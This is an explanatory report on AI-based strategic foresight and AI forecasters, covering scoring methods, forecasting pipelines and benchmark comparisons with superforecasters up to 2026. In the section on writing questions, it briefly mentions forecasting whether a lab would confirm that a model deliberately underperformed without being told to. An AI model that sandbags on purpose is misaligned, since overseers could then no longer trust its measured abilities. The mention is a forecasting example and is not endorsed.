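# AI Systems for Strategic Foresight and for Forecasting Near-Term AI Capabilities

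## What is an AI system for strategic foresight, and what is it meant to improve?

An AI system for strategic foresight is software, usually built around a large language model, that helps people work out what may happen so that they can make better decisions now. Strategic foresight is the organised work of producing forecasts, scenarios and early warnings to inform those decisions. Ministries, armed forces and companies have long done this work with human staff, many of whom now use AI for it. The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* reports a survey of 167 practitioners, conducted with the World Economic Forum, in which most said they already used AI to scan for signs of change, analyse large datasets and support scenario writing.

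The easiest of these systems to test is the AI forecaster, a language model, usually combined with search and other software, that gives probabilities for future events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported that the best AI forecasters scored 68.8 on one public index of accuracy, against 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. AI systems for strategic foresight are meant to improve situational awareness, meaning a decision-maker's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.

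### Forecasting, scenarios and monitoring

A forecaster estimates how likely an event is. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a user typing "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" into a search box. Nobody can score an answer to that question, so the software has to operationalise it, which means turning it into one or more questions that each have a date and a rule for deciding the answer. One might be whether a model from a British company will rank among the top ten on a named test on a named day. The software then estimates a probability for each question and explains how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind.

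Scenario work deals with what might happen and what would drive it. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* describes a simple method in which planners cross two large uncertainties, such as whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to each other, to get four possible worlds. They then see how a policy would fare in each. They don't have to say which world is most likely, and many practitioners would refuse to. The OECD's *Futures & Foresight* guide states that practitioners pick signs of change that challenge an organisation's view of the world, rather than using probabilities to judge whether those signs will "come true". Forethought's automated version would have language models play the main actors, with another model as referee, and run the story hundreds of times. Scenarios are hard to check,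 because no one can tell until 2030 whether a scenario set in that year is more than a coherent story.

Monitoring means finding out what is happening now. It includes horizon scanning, which is the systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities, and the analysis of open sources such as news reports and financial disclosures. A language model can read far more of this material than an analyst can, and can suggest why a company or government acted as it did. Forethought notes that this analysis is limited because actors often hide the most in the cases where it would be most valuable.

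Forecasters and scenario planners have tended to distrust each other. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), planners think there are too many possible futures to judge anything beyond plausibility, while forecasters think they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic propose using scenarios to find the questions worth asking and forecasts to show which way events are heading. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative has since developed a five-step procedure that combines the two methods. Using an AI-generated map of related questions, RAND tried the procedure on the question of how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) as desktop products.

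### Three levels of situational awareness

The idea of situational awareness comes from aviation. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 by three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, illustrates the levels with a fighter pilot. The pilot identifies several aircraft as enemy fighters (perceiving) and recognises their arrangement as a known formation (understanding). The pilot then works out from the formation and the positions of both sides how the enemy will probably attack (projecting), and so which evasive manoeuvre to make.

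A pilot can fail at any level. In accident reports on commercial airliners, Endsley found that problems with attention while taking in data accounted for 31% of accidents involving pilot error. A novice may see everything a veteran sees and still miss what it means. More data can also make matters worse. The command centre in the 1991 Gulf War was equipped to handle over 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day, and Endsley and Jones thought data flows of that size already exceeded what people could sort.

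The levels carry over to an office. An official in a finance ministry may know that a new AI model can do a certain kind of accounting work, without grasping what that means for the ministry's own tax inspectors or having any view of what next year's model will do. Monitoring mostly serves the first two levels, while forecasts and scenarios serve the third. Endsley and Jones also place awareness in the individual person. A correct forecast in a report that nobody opens therefore adds nothing to it. (AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it, which is a separate subject.)

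### From expert judgement to superforecasters

Most of what researchers know about measuring foresight goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts fundamentally disagreed about how the cold war was going, and he began collecting predictions that could later be proved right or wrong. His resulting 2005 book covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with a single idea.

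*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) warns against citing the book as proof that political forecasting is hopeless, as people often do. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity, so no one won or lost in public, and nothing in the study pushed them to do their best.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) recounts that a 2011 report for the US National Academy of Sciences urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, then paid five university groups to compete from 2011 to 2015 at forecasting the answers to hundreds of questions about matters such as oil prices, naval clashes and changes of leader. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won every year. Its best method of combining their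 answers put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

The group had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so it could tell what helped. Tetlock and colleagues attribute improvements of roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them against common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets (where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability). The statistical methods used to combine the forecasts added another 35%. Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These superforecasters held their lead from year to year, which is the main evidence that forecasting is partly a skill. Some of the experts the project consulted had expected them to slip back towards the average, as people do when their early success was luck.

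*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later analysis surprised the team by attributing more than half of the gain from training, teamwork and elite grouping to less random scatter in the forecasts. The rest came from reduced bias and better information.

### How to score a probability

Strategic foresight needs numerical probabilities. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They put its chances at roughly 30% but told Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". One officer later explained that they had meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took the phrase as more encouraging. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use the case in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* to argue that analysts should state probabilities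 as figures.

Once they do, anyone can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (*f* − *o*)². Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8:

- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.
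- A forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 either way.

Researchers average these scores over many questions. A forecaster gains nothing by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Statisticians call such a score "strictly proper", and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) cites this property as a merit of the measure. For example, someone who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8 can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 1 instead gives a worse expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and reporting 0.6 also gives 0.20.

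Easy questions give everybody low scores, so comparing forecasters' published scores is fair only when they answered the same questions or someone has adjusted for difficulty. Some researchers, including Mellers and colleagues in their 2015 paper, also use an older version of the score that adds up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no". This version runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every figure. For example, a forecast of 0.75 for an event that happens scores 0.125 on the older version and 0.0625 on the version above.

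Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty of them will happen. Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, and Tetlock and colleagues found about as little overconfidence in the Good Judgment Project. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a fifth of the questions in a contest resolve to "yes", someone who answers 20% to every question is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16.

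A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. Good forecasters start from one and adjust it to the case, but people often ignore it and focus on vivid details instead. The hard part is deciding which events count as similar. In a 2023 article, Mellers and colleagues discuss whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a partial precedent, but circumstances in 2023 differed from those in 1962, and a single case can't give a reliable rate. It is similarly hard to decide what counts as a precedent for new AI capabilities. Forethought says base rates are least useful for some of the most important questions, which need fresh reasoning instead.

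### From a question to a changed decision

For a forecast to improve what an organisation does, several things have to go right in turn:

1. Someone chooses a question that bears on a decision.
2. A person or a machine makes a forecast.
3. The forecast is accurate.
4. It arrives while there is still time to act.
5. Someone with authority understands it and believes it.
6. That person decides differently as a result.

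The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts, which is only part of what makes them useful for decisions. Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million on a safeguard that would prevent a loss of £50 million. On those figures alone, the safeguard is worth buying whenever the probability of the threat is above 20%. If the threat then materialises, raising the estimate from 60% to 90% would have improved the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.01, but the ministry would have bought the safeguard at either estimate. Raising it from 15% to 25% would have led the ministry to buy the safeguard, even though the score would still have been poor, at about 0.56.

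The later links have a bad record. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, noted early in the Biden administration that successful American experiments in geopolitical forecasting had lapsed, and blamed bureaucratic politics and inertia rather than the science. The OECD guide describes a general "impact gap", in which governments produce good foresight but underuse it because senior people do not back it or are uncomfortable with uncertainty. Forethought expects AI tools to meet the same resistance. Even if a tool would benefit an organisation as a whole, someone inside has to stake their reputation on introducing it.

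Automation could also deprive decision-makers of useful discussion, for example if a minister simply receives a finished probability from an AI system. Harford argues that a scenario exercise is valuable partly because experts and decision-makers have to sit down and think together, and the Government Office for Science says the discussion is often as important as the document it produces.

### Why near-term AI capabilities matter

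A capability is something an AI system can be shown to do under stated conditions, such as finding a certain kind of security flaw without human help. Organisations have to prepare for new capabilities before they appear. A regulator needs to know which capabilities to write rules for, because drafting and consultation take time and a rule written for last year's systems may not cover the dangers of newer ones. A ministry has to make decisions about budgets, training and the defence of public networks, often a year or more ahead. An AI laboratory has to decide which tests and safeguards must be ready before it finishes training a model whose abilities it does not yet know.

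All three therefore depend on lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the event it concerns. If an accurate warning comes three months before a capability does, a laboratory that needs six weeks to add a safeguard can use it, but a regulator that needs nine months to make a rule cannot, unless it has prepared a draft beforehand. Forethought argues for automating some monitoring and forecasting partly because AI progress may become too fast for people to follow unaided. Forecasters can extrapolate from measurements such as the length of task that AI systems can complete. However, laboratories see their own unreleased models first, so the organisations that need the most time to prepare often start with the least information.

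## How does an AI forecaster turn a question into a probability?

An AI forecaster first makes the question precise, then looks for base rates and recent news. It produces several probabilities and combines them into one, which it may then correct and explain. Language models carry out most of these steps. The software around them, called the scaffold, directs their searches and passes results from one step to the next. This section follows Forethought's example question, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?", through each step, using made-up probabilities to show the arithmetic.

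### Making the question precise

In the operationalisation given earlier, a British company's model has to rank in the top ten on a named test, and the date could be set at 1 December 2028. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the probability may be high if it counts as British and low if it doesn't. Neither version of the question would help a user who really wanted to know about jobs. Forethought therefore suggests that the software explore several versions and pick a few, perhaps with the user's help.

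Software can already write precise questions in bulk. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, started with 2,500 items, mostly from news articles, and had an agent with web search draft one to seven questions from each. After further checks, the system produced 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and later resolved them automatically.

Questions whose answers would matter to a strategist are harder to write. In 2026 one of the company's researchers tried to produce some, starting with twelve broad questions about AI strategy, such as whether AI will concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. Language models broke each one into narrower questions, and then into questions with dates and resolution rules. The researcher picked the three most promising from each of the twelve and had an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus split each of the 36 into ten research questions.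 The five most interesting sets went forward to full research and a forecast.

Some of the results were good. To help predict whether countries would cooperate to restrict dangerous uses of AI, the system suggested forecasting whether the United States and China would set up a joint group by the end of 2027 to check that each was keeping its safety commitments. The research was often accurate and thorough, for example on which federal laws might override state AI laws. The researcher gave the system 9 out of 10 for finding important questions and 7 for researching them, but only 6.5 each for finding forecastable stand-ins and for the forecasts themselves.

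Many of the questions the models wrote needed revision. They asked about outdated AI systems and tests that newer systems had already mastered, added needless conditions, and set deadlines too early to be interesting. The research agent sometimes collected evidence without reasoning from it. When forecasting whether a laboratory would confirm that a model had deliberately underperformed without being told to, the agent gave too much weight to the absence of such cases in about 3,000 records examined by a British government institute, and too little to how more capable models might behave over the following two years. This is a serious fault in a tool for anticipating AI capabilities, because the available record always comes from systems weaker than those being forecast.

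The researcher concluded that a useful system was feasible if people guided it and chose its questions, but that it was not yet ready to run unsupervised. The scores were one person's rough impressions of hand-picked examples, and the experiment did not measure accuracy.

### Finding base rates and evidence

With a precise question, the forecaster can look for a base rate. For the British model, it might count how often companies outside the top ten have moved into the top ten within two years. If 10 out of 100 have done so, the base rate is 10%. It then looks for reasons British companies might do better or worse, such as their funding or access to chips. It treats each reason as a sub-question and runs separate searches for it.

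*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes the system that the forecasting company Cassi was using in January 2026. The system wrote sub-questions and search queries, retrieved current material, and filtered it for relevance and recency. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5) then made forecasts, and another model analysed their reasoning to produce a final forecast.

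Simple systems write all their search queries at the start, which fails when one result has to guide the next search. *One Shot Is Not Enough* describes a bot asked to forecast how often a court would agree to hear cases over about two months. A good forecaster would have worked backwards through the court's official records, year by year, until the seasonal pattern was clear. The bot sent all its queries at once and could not follow links or open PDFs, so it never found the base rate.

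*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measures how search affects forecasting accuracy. The paper's system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, lets each agent choose its next search after reading the results of the last. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 when the model wrote three queries in advance, and 0.1140 when it could search step by step. With a weaker search service, queries written in advance barely helped, which may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from search.

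The gap was much larger on 64 questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts. The system scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, traced how an AI forecaster's estimate changes during a search. At every step, the forecaster updates a short note containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one run, the estimate began at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 when the model read that such renamings usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when the model found that Google Maps had changed its label, and stayed there for seven more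 steps. The model then reasoned that the site used fixed map images, which could take years to replace, and submitted a final estimate of 0.28. WorldAtlas did not show the new name by the deadline. The other four runs did not take the fixed images into account, and the average of all five estimates was 0.57.

Keeping the note improved accuracy with two of Google's Gemini models but not with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Murphy also tried a more formal method based on Bayes' rule, which works with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p*, written logit(*p*), is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. The method adds up the evidence as follows:

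logit(final) = logit(starting) + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

Each λ is positive if the search result is more typical of a world where the event happens than of one where it doesn't, and negative if the reverse is true. Setting α below 1 accounts for news stories that repeat each other. On 80 questions, this method did clearly worse than letting the model state a new probability after each search. The weakness may lie in the λs, because they came from a language model's 0-to-10 ratings of how typical each result was.

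Many forecasters also consult prediction markets. When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improves the Brier score by nearly 0.01. On 76 questions taken from prediction platforms, giving the AIA Forecaster the market price improved its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075. A question written for one user about British AI will rarely have a market, so scores achieved with market prices may overstate how well a system would do on such a question.

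### Filtering by date

For a question about 2028, filtering by date mainly removes stale pages. It matters more in a backtest, where the answer may already be online. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information about a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned a July 2025 price from a live display on the web page. They estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, which changed their score by less than 1% even on pessimistic assumptions. But when they ran the system with another model, 17% of the news queries leaked, affecting 57% of the questions and making that model's excellent score worthless.

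Murphy filters searches by date, uses a second model to check the results for leaks, limits the dates that data tools can return, and blocks websites that hold the answers. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through.

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a stricter method. The company stores tens of thousands of web pages for each question before the answer is known, and its server blocks anything dated after the simulated forecast date. The company can test a change to its forecaster on 1,907 past questions within hours, for about $2,000. In a live tournament, the developers would have to wait months to learn whether the change had helped.

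### Combining several forecasts

Two runs of the same model on the same question can give quite different answers, because they follow different searches and because the model's output is partly random. Suppose three runs put the chance of a British model in the top ten at 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. Their ordinary average is 0.18. If *p̄* is the average forecast and *o* the outcome, then

average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

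The term on the left is the expected Brier score of a single run, and the first term on the right is the score of the average forecast. The last term measures how widely the runs differ and is never negative, so averaging can't do worse, on average, than picking a run at random. If no British model makes the top ten, the three runs score 0.044 on average and the average forecast scores 0.034. The best single run may still beat the average forecast, as it did on the WorldAtlas question, but nobody can tell beforehand which run that will be.

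Averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the AIA Forecaster's score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs. Using the median, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, made almost no difference.

Other systems average the log-odds and convert the result back into a probability:

*p̂* = sigmoid(average of logit(*pᵢ*)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

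The three forecasts have log-odds of −2.94, −1.39 and −0.85. These average −1.73, which converts to a probability of 0.15, compared with 0.18 from averaging the probabilities directly. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so moving from 5% to 1% is as large a change as moving from 50% to 16%. A confident run therefore shifts the result more than it would in ordinary averaging, which helps if the run has found decisive evidence and hurts if it has misread a page. Murphy found a small improvement over ordinary averaging.

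Another model can also read all the runs and produce the final forecast. When Alur and colleagues tried the simplest version, it scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor that looks for disagreements between the runs and searches for facts to settle them. On the British question, it might find that one run had counted Google DeepMind and the others had not. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average only when its confidence in the change is high. This lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. In Murphy's preliminary tests, however, a similar supervisor did worse than averaging.

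Forecasts for related questions can also contradict each other. Any model in the top five is also in the top ten, yet a system that answers the two questions separately may give the top five a higher probability. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote related versions of each question, a forecaster answered them all, and a small model was trained to read the forecasts with their reasoning and revise them together. This cut contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs of the original question. When the small model saw the forecasts without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from comparing the reasoning.

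### Correcting the probability

Language models have often been too cautious, giving 60% to events that deserved 85%. Alur and colleagues suspect that the training that makes models agreeable to users is responsible. Changing the instructions did little to help, so they corrected the numbers afterwards with a method called Platt scaling:

*p′* = sigmoid(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*)

If *a* is greater than 1, the formula pushes probabilities away from 0.50. The second number, *b*, raises or lowers all the forecasts, and many systems leave it at 0. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78, the 0.15 for the British model becomes 0.07, and a forecast of 0.50 doesn't change.

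The correction worsens forecasts on the wrong side of 50% and can push those on the right side too far. For example, moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 74% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. Developers can estimate *a* from past questions, but Bridgewater used a fixed value of √3 (about 1.73) from earlier theoretical work to avoid overfitting to the benchmark. A value fitted on a different set of questions helped less.

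Tests of recalibration have given different results:

| Forecasts tested | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, using o3 | Improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076 |
| Bots in tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, first half of 2025 | Improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions |
| Murphy's forecaster, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | No clear gain |
| Yuan and colleagues' forecaster, using GPT-5.1 | 1.7% worse |

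The newer models may need less correction. Cassi does not recalibrate, because it finds current models already broadly well calibrated. But the tests also differed in other ways. For example, Murphy's forecaster had access to market prices, and in his early trials with another model, recalibration helped less when prices were available. A developer would have to check each new model on resolved questions, since a correction that suited an older model could make a newer one overconfident.

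### Training on what happened

The systems described so far mostly use general-purpose models. Developers can also train a model specifically to forecast, using questions that have already resolved. The method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) depends on a model's knowledge stopping at a certain date, so that the model has no information about later events.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b to estimate probabilities. The training used about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each with its own reasoning and probability. Reinforcement learning then made the better-scoring answers more likely. If the event happened,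 an answer of 0.8 scored better than 0.5, so the training strengthened the reasoning that led to 0.8.

On new questions, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Training without Mantic's research and forecasting tools raised the score by only 3 points. With one of those tools, the model describes different ways the event could happen and gives each a weight and a likely timing. For British AI, one scenario might be a new company raising a very large sum, and another a breakthrough at an existing company. The software then combines the scenarios to calculate the probability that the event happens by the deadline.

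In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (14 billion parameters) on prediction-market questions and news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of much larger models of the time.

Outcomes are a noisy training signal. If a model correctly judges an event to be 90% likely and it doesn't happen, the training penalises good reasoning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can be rewarded for a yes/no forecast without having reasoned properly, and that similar events are often too rare to learn from. Developers therefore need many good questions. In *Curating the Future*, training directly on questions generated from the news made the models worse, and they improved only after the researchers selected the questions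 carefully.

A trained model is also useful in combination with other models because it makes different mistakes. Mantic found that its best combination of five forecasts used two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining just those two helped little.

### How much the scaffold adds

In the four quarterly tournaments that Metaculus held for bots from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots using the best models finished in the top five. By the autumn of 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers who answered a survey were using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds became noticeable. The five best bots beat a plain version of the same model by between 5 and 11 points per question. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improved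 scores by as much as roughly nine months of model progress.

In the survey, prize-winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, against 7 for the rest, and 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Bots that drew on more sources of research tended to score higher, although no single search service was consistently the best. Of the top 15 winners, 40% calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. These are correlations in a small group, and they may arise because skilled developers do more of all these things.

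A strong model can make up for a simple scaffold. In January 2026 xAI's entry tied with Cassi's for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters. xAI's entry used an early version of Grok 4.20 with search tools and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts. By July Cassi had refined how its system gathers and organises information, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked Cassi's system first among the AI systems.

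The best scaffold also depends on the model. FutureSearch ran the same models through its own software and through the agent software that each model's developer supplies. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better with its developer's software, on a measure similar to the Brier score, but cost about four times as much to run. For Claude Opus 4.8 at a comparable setting, the switch made no significant difference.

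### Explaining the forecast, and Forethought's proposals

The last stage is to explain the result. For the British question, a useful explanation would give the 7%, note that it leaves out Google DeepMind, and list the evidence that could change it. An honest explanation would also have to mention that the written reasoning supported 15% and that a formula recalibrated this to 7%. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench score only the probability, so they give developers little reason to improve explanations.

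Forethought wants to make the whole process as easy as a web search, an idea it calls "ambient superforecasting". Language models can already make questions precise, find base rates and estimate probabilities, and FutureSearch sells access to a forecaster that costs about $1 per question to run with a leading model. Several other features are still proposals. The tool would warn users about subjects where its record is weak, and show which disagreements account for most of the differences between forecasts. It might also send each question to a model specialised in its field, draw on the user's private data, and improve by writing its own questions and learning from the outcomes. Forethought considers even a mediocre forecaster useful if it fits into people's work, since most people now rely on intuition and pundits.

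Forethought also proposes automating open-source intelligence, meaning the analysis of public information. Someone reading about a company's announcement could click on the claim to get a page on the company's likely motives and what the news implies. One program would compare each news story with a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, and another would summarise the findings. If a company blamed a foreign government for a cyberattack and its competitors blamed an insider, the tool would estimate the probability of each account and let readers enter their own starting assumptions.

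Language models can already do parts of this, but the complete system is only a design. Forethought suggests starting with one field, such as geopolitics or advanced technology, or with a newsletter that summarises existing analysis. It expects accuracy to be a major problem, because plausible explanations are easy to generate and public information may never show which one is right. People who know such tools are monitoring them would also have more reason to be careful about what they reveal. Forethought therefore proposes first building a track record on questions such as company earnings, where incentives are fairly clear and outcomes eventually become public.

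## How accurate are AI forecasters on world events?

On short-term questions about public events, the best AI forecasters are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters. The main evidence comes from two continuing tests, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, in which forecasters submit probabilities before anyone knows the answers. Professionals beat the best bots comfortably in mid-2025, but by the summer of 2026 neither test showed a clear difference between them. This evidence is limited, partly because ForecastBench's human scores date from 2024 and partly because its forecasters can see market prices for half the questions.

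### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an automated system that issues new questions every two weeks and updates its rankings every night. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

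AI systems enter at different times and so answer different questions. To compare them, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For market questions in the main ranking, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. If *f* is the forecast, *m* the market price and *o* the outcome, then

adjusted score = (*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

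A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the market probability of an event is 0.70 and a forecaster gives 0.80. If the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

The institute then converts the result to an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is what someone would get by always answering 50%. For market questions the formula is

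index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

When the institute tested the method on simulated forecasters, its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with their true ability, compared with 0.64 for a ranking by ordinary Brier scores.

A new system joins the main ranking only after 50 days, because its early score depends on which questions happen to resolve first. It can appear sooner, usually after about ten days, in a preliminary ranking that covers only dataset questions. Some premature announcements came from confusing the two rankings. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), commentators declared in March 2026 that AI had caught up with superforecasters because four Google DeepMind models were above them in the preliminary ranking. By April, only one of the four still was.

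### The July 2026 result

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters in the main ranking. The best of them, Cassi's system, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 when compared with the superforecasters, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. All are well above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

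A study can miss a real difference, especially when its margins of error are wide. The institute said its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, but could change as more questions resolved.

AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them in the preliminary ranking. The institute considered the market questions more important because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and working out base rates. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

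The institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026. It appears not to have published any results by early December, so the comparison still depends on the earlier results.

### Is the human baseline fair?

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days of the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that comparing constantly improving software with two-year-old human forecasts is unfair. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their normal work.

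The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is only partly convincing, because ForecastBench uses the median of their answers, which already removes much of the error that any one of them makes. They did miss the benefit of debating the questions, and nobody knows how much that would have helped them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. That complaint is also weaker now, because Cassi's system and other leading entries combine several forecasts.

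The age of the baseline is a more serious problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published data, found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. AI entries had answered as many as 3,076, none of which were among the 57. Comparing the two groups therefore depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited from their mix of nearly settled and wide-open questions, and found that correcting for the mix would change their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check does not rule out other differences between the 2024 and 2026 questions.

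Today's superforecasters might also do better than they did in 2024, because they can use AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of the field, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

Index figures from different months are also hard to compare. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. In August Cassi's system led them by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty in the formula above, which had risen by 37% as new questions resolved. Working backwards through the formula shows that the best AI system went from about 0.002 worse than the market price in April to 0.022 better in August, a much larger improvement than the rise from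 75.8 to 76.6 suggests.

Some superforecasters have doubts about what an AI win on ForecastBench would mean. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes several who were surveyed on the subject. They pointed out that the benchmark tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck. They also thought many of the questions favoured AI because they concern weather, sport and financial data. Good Judgment makes a similar criticism of the market questions, which are supposed to test judgement. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and Good Judgment argues that this requires little judgement because a sports database could settle it.

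### Do AI forecasters beat the market price?

Each market question comes with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The human forecasters saw these prices too, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% looked "about right". Good Judgment is concerned that an AI system could score well by repeating the price. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

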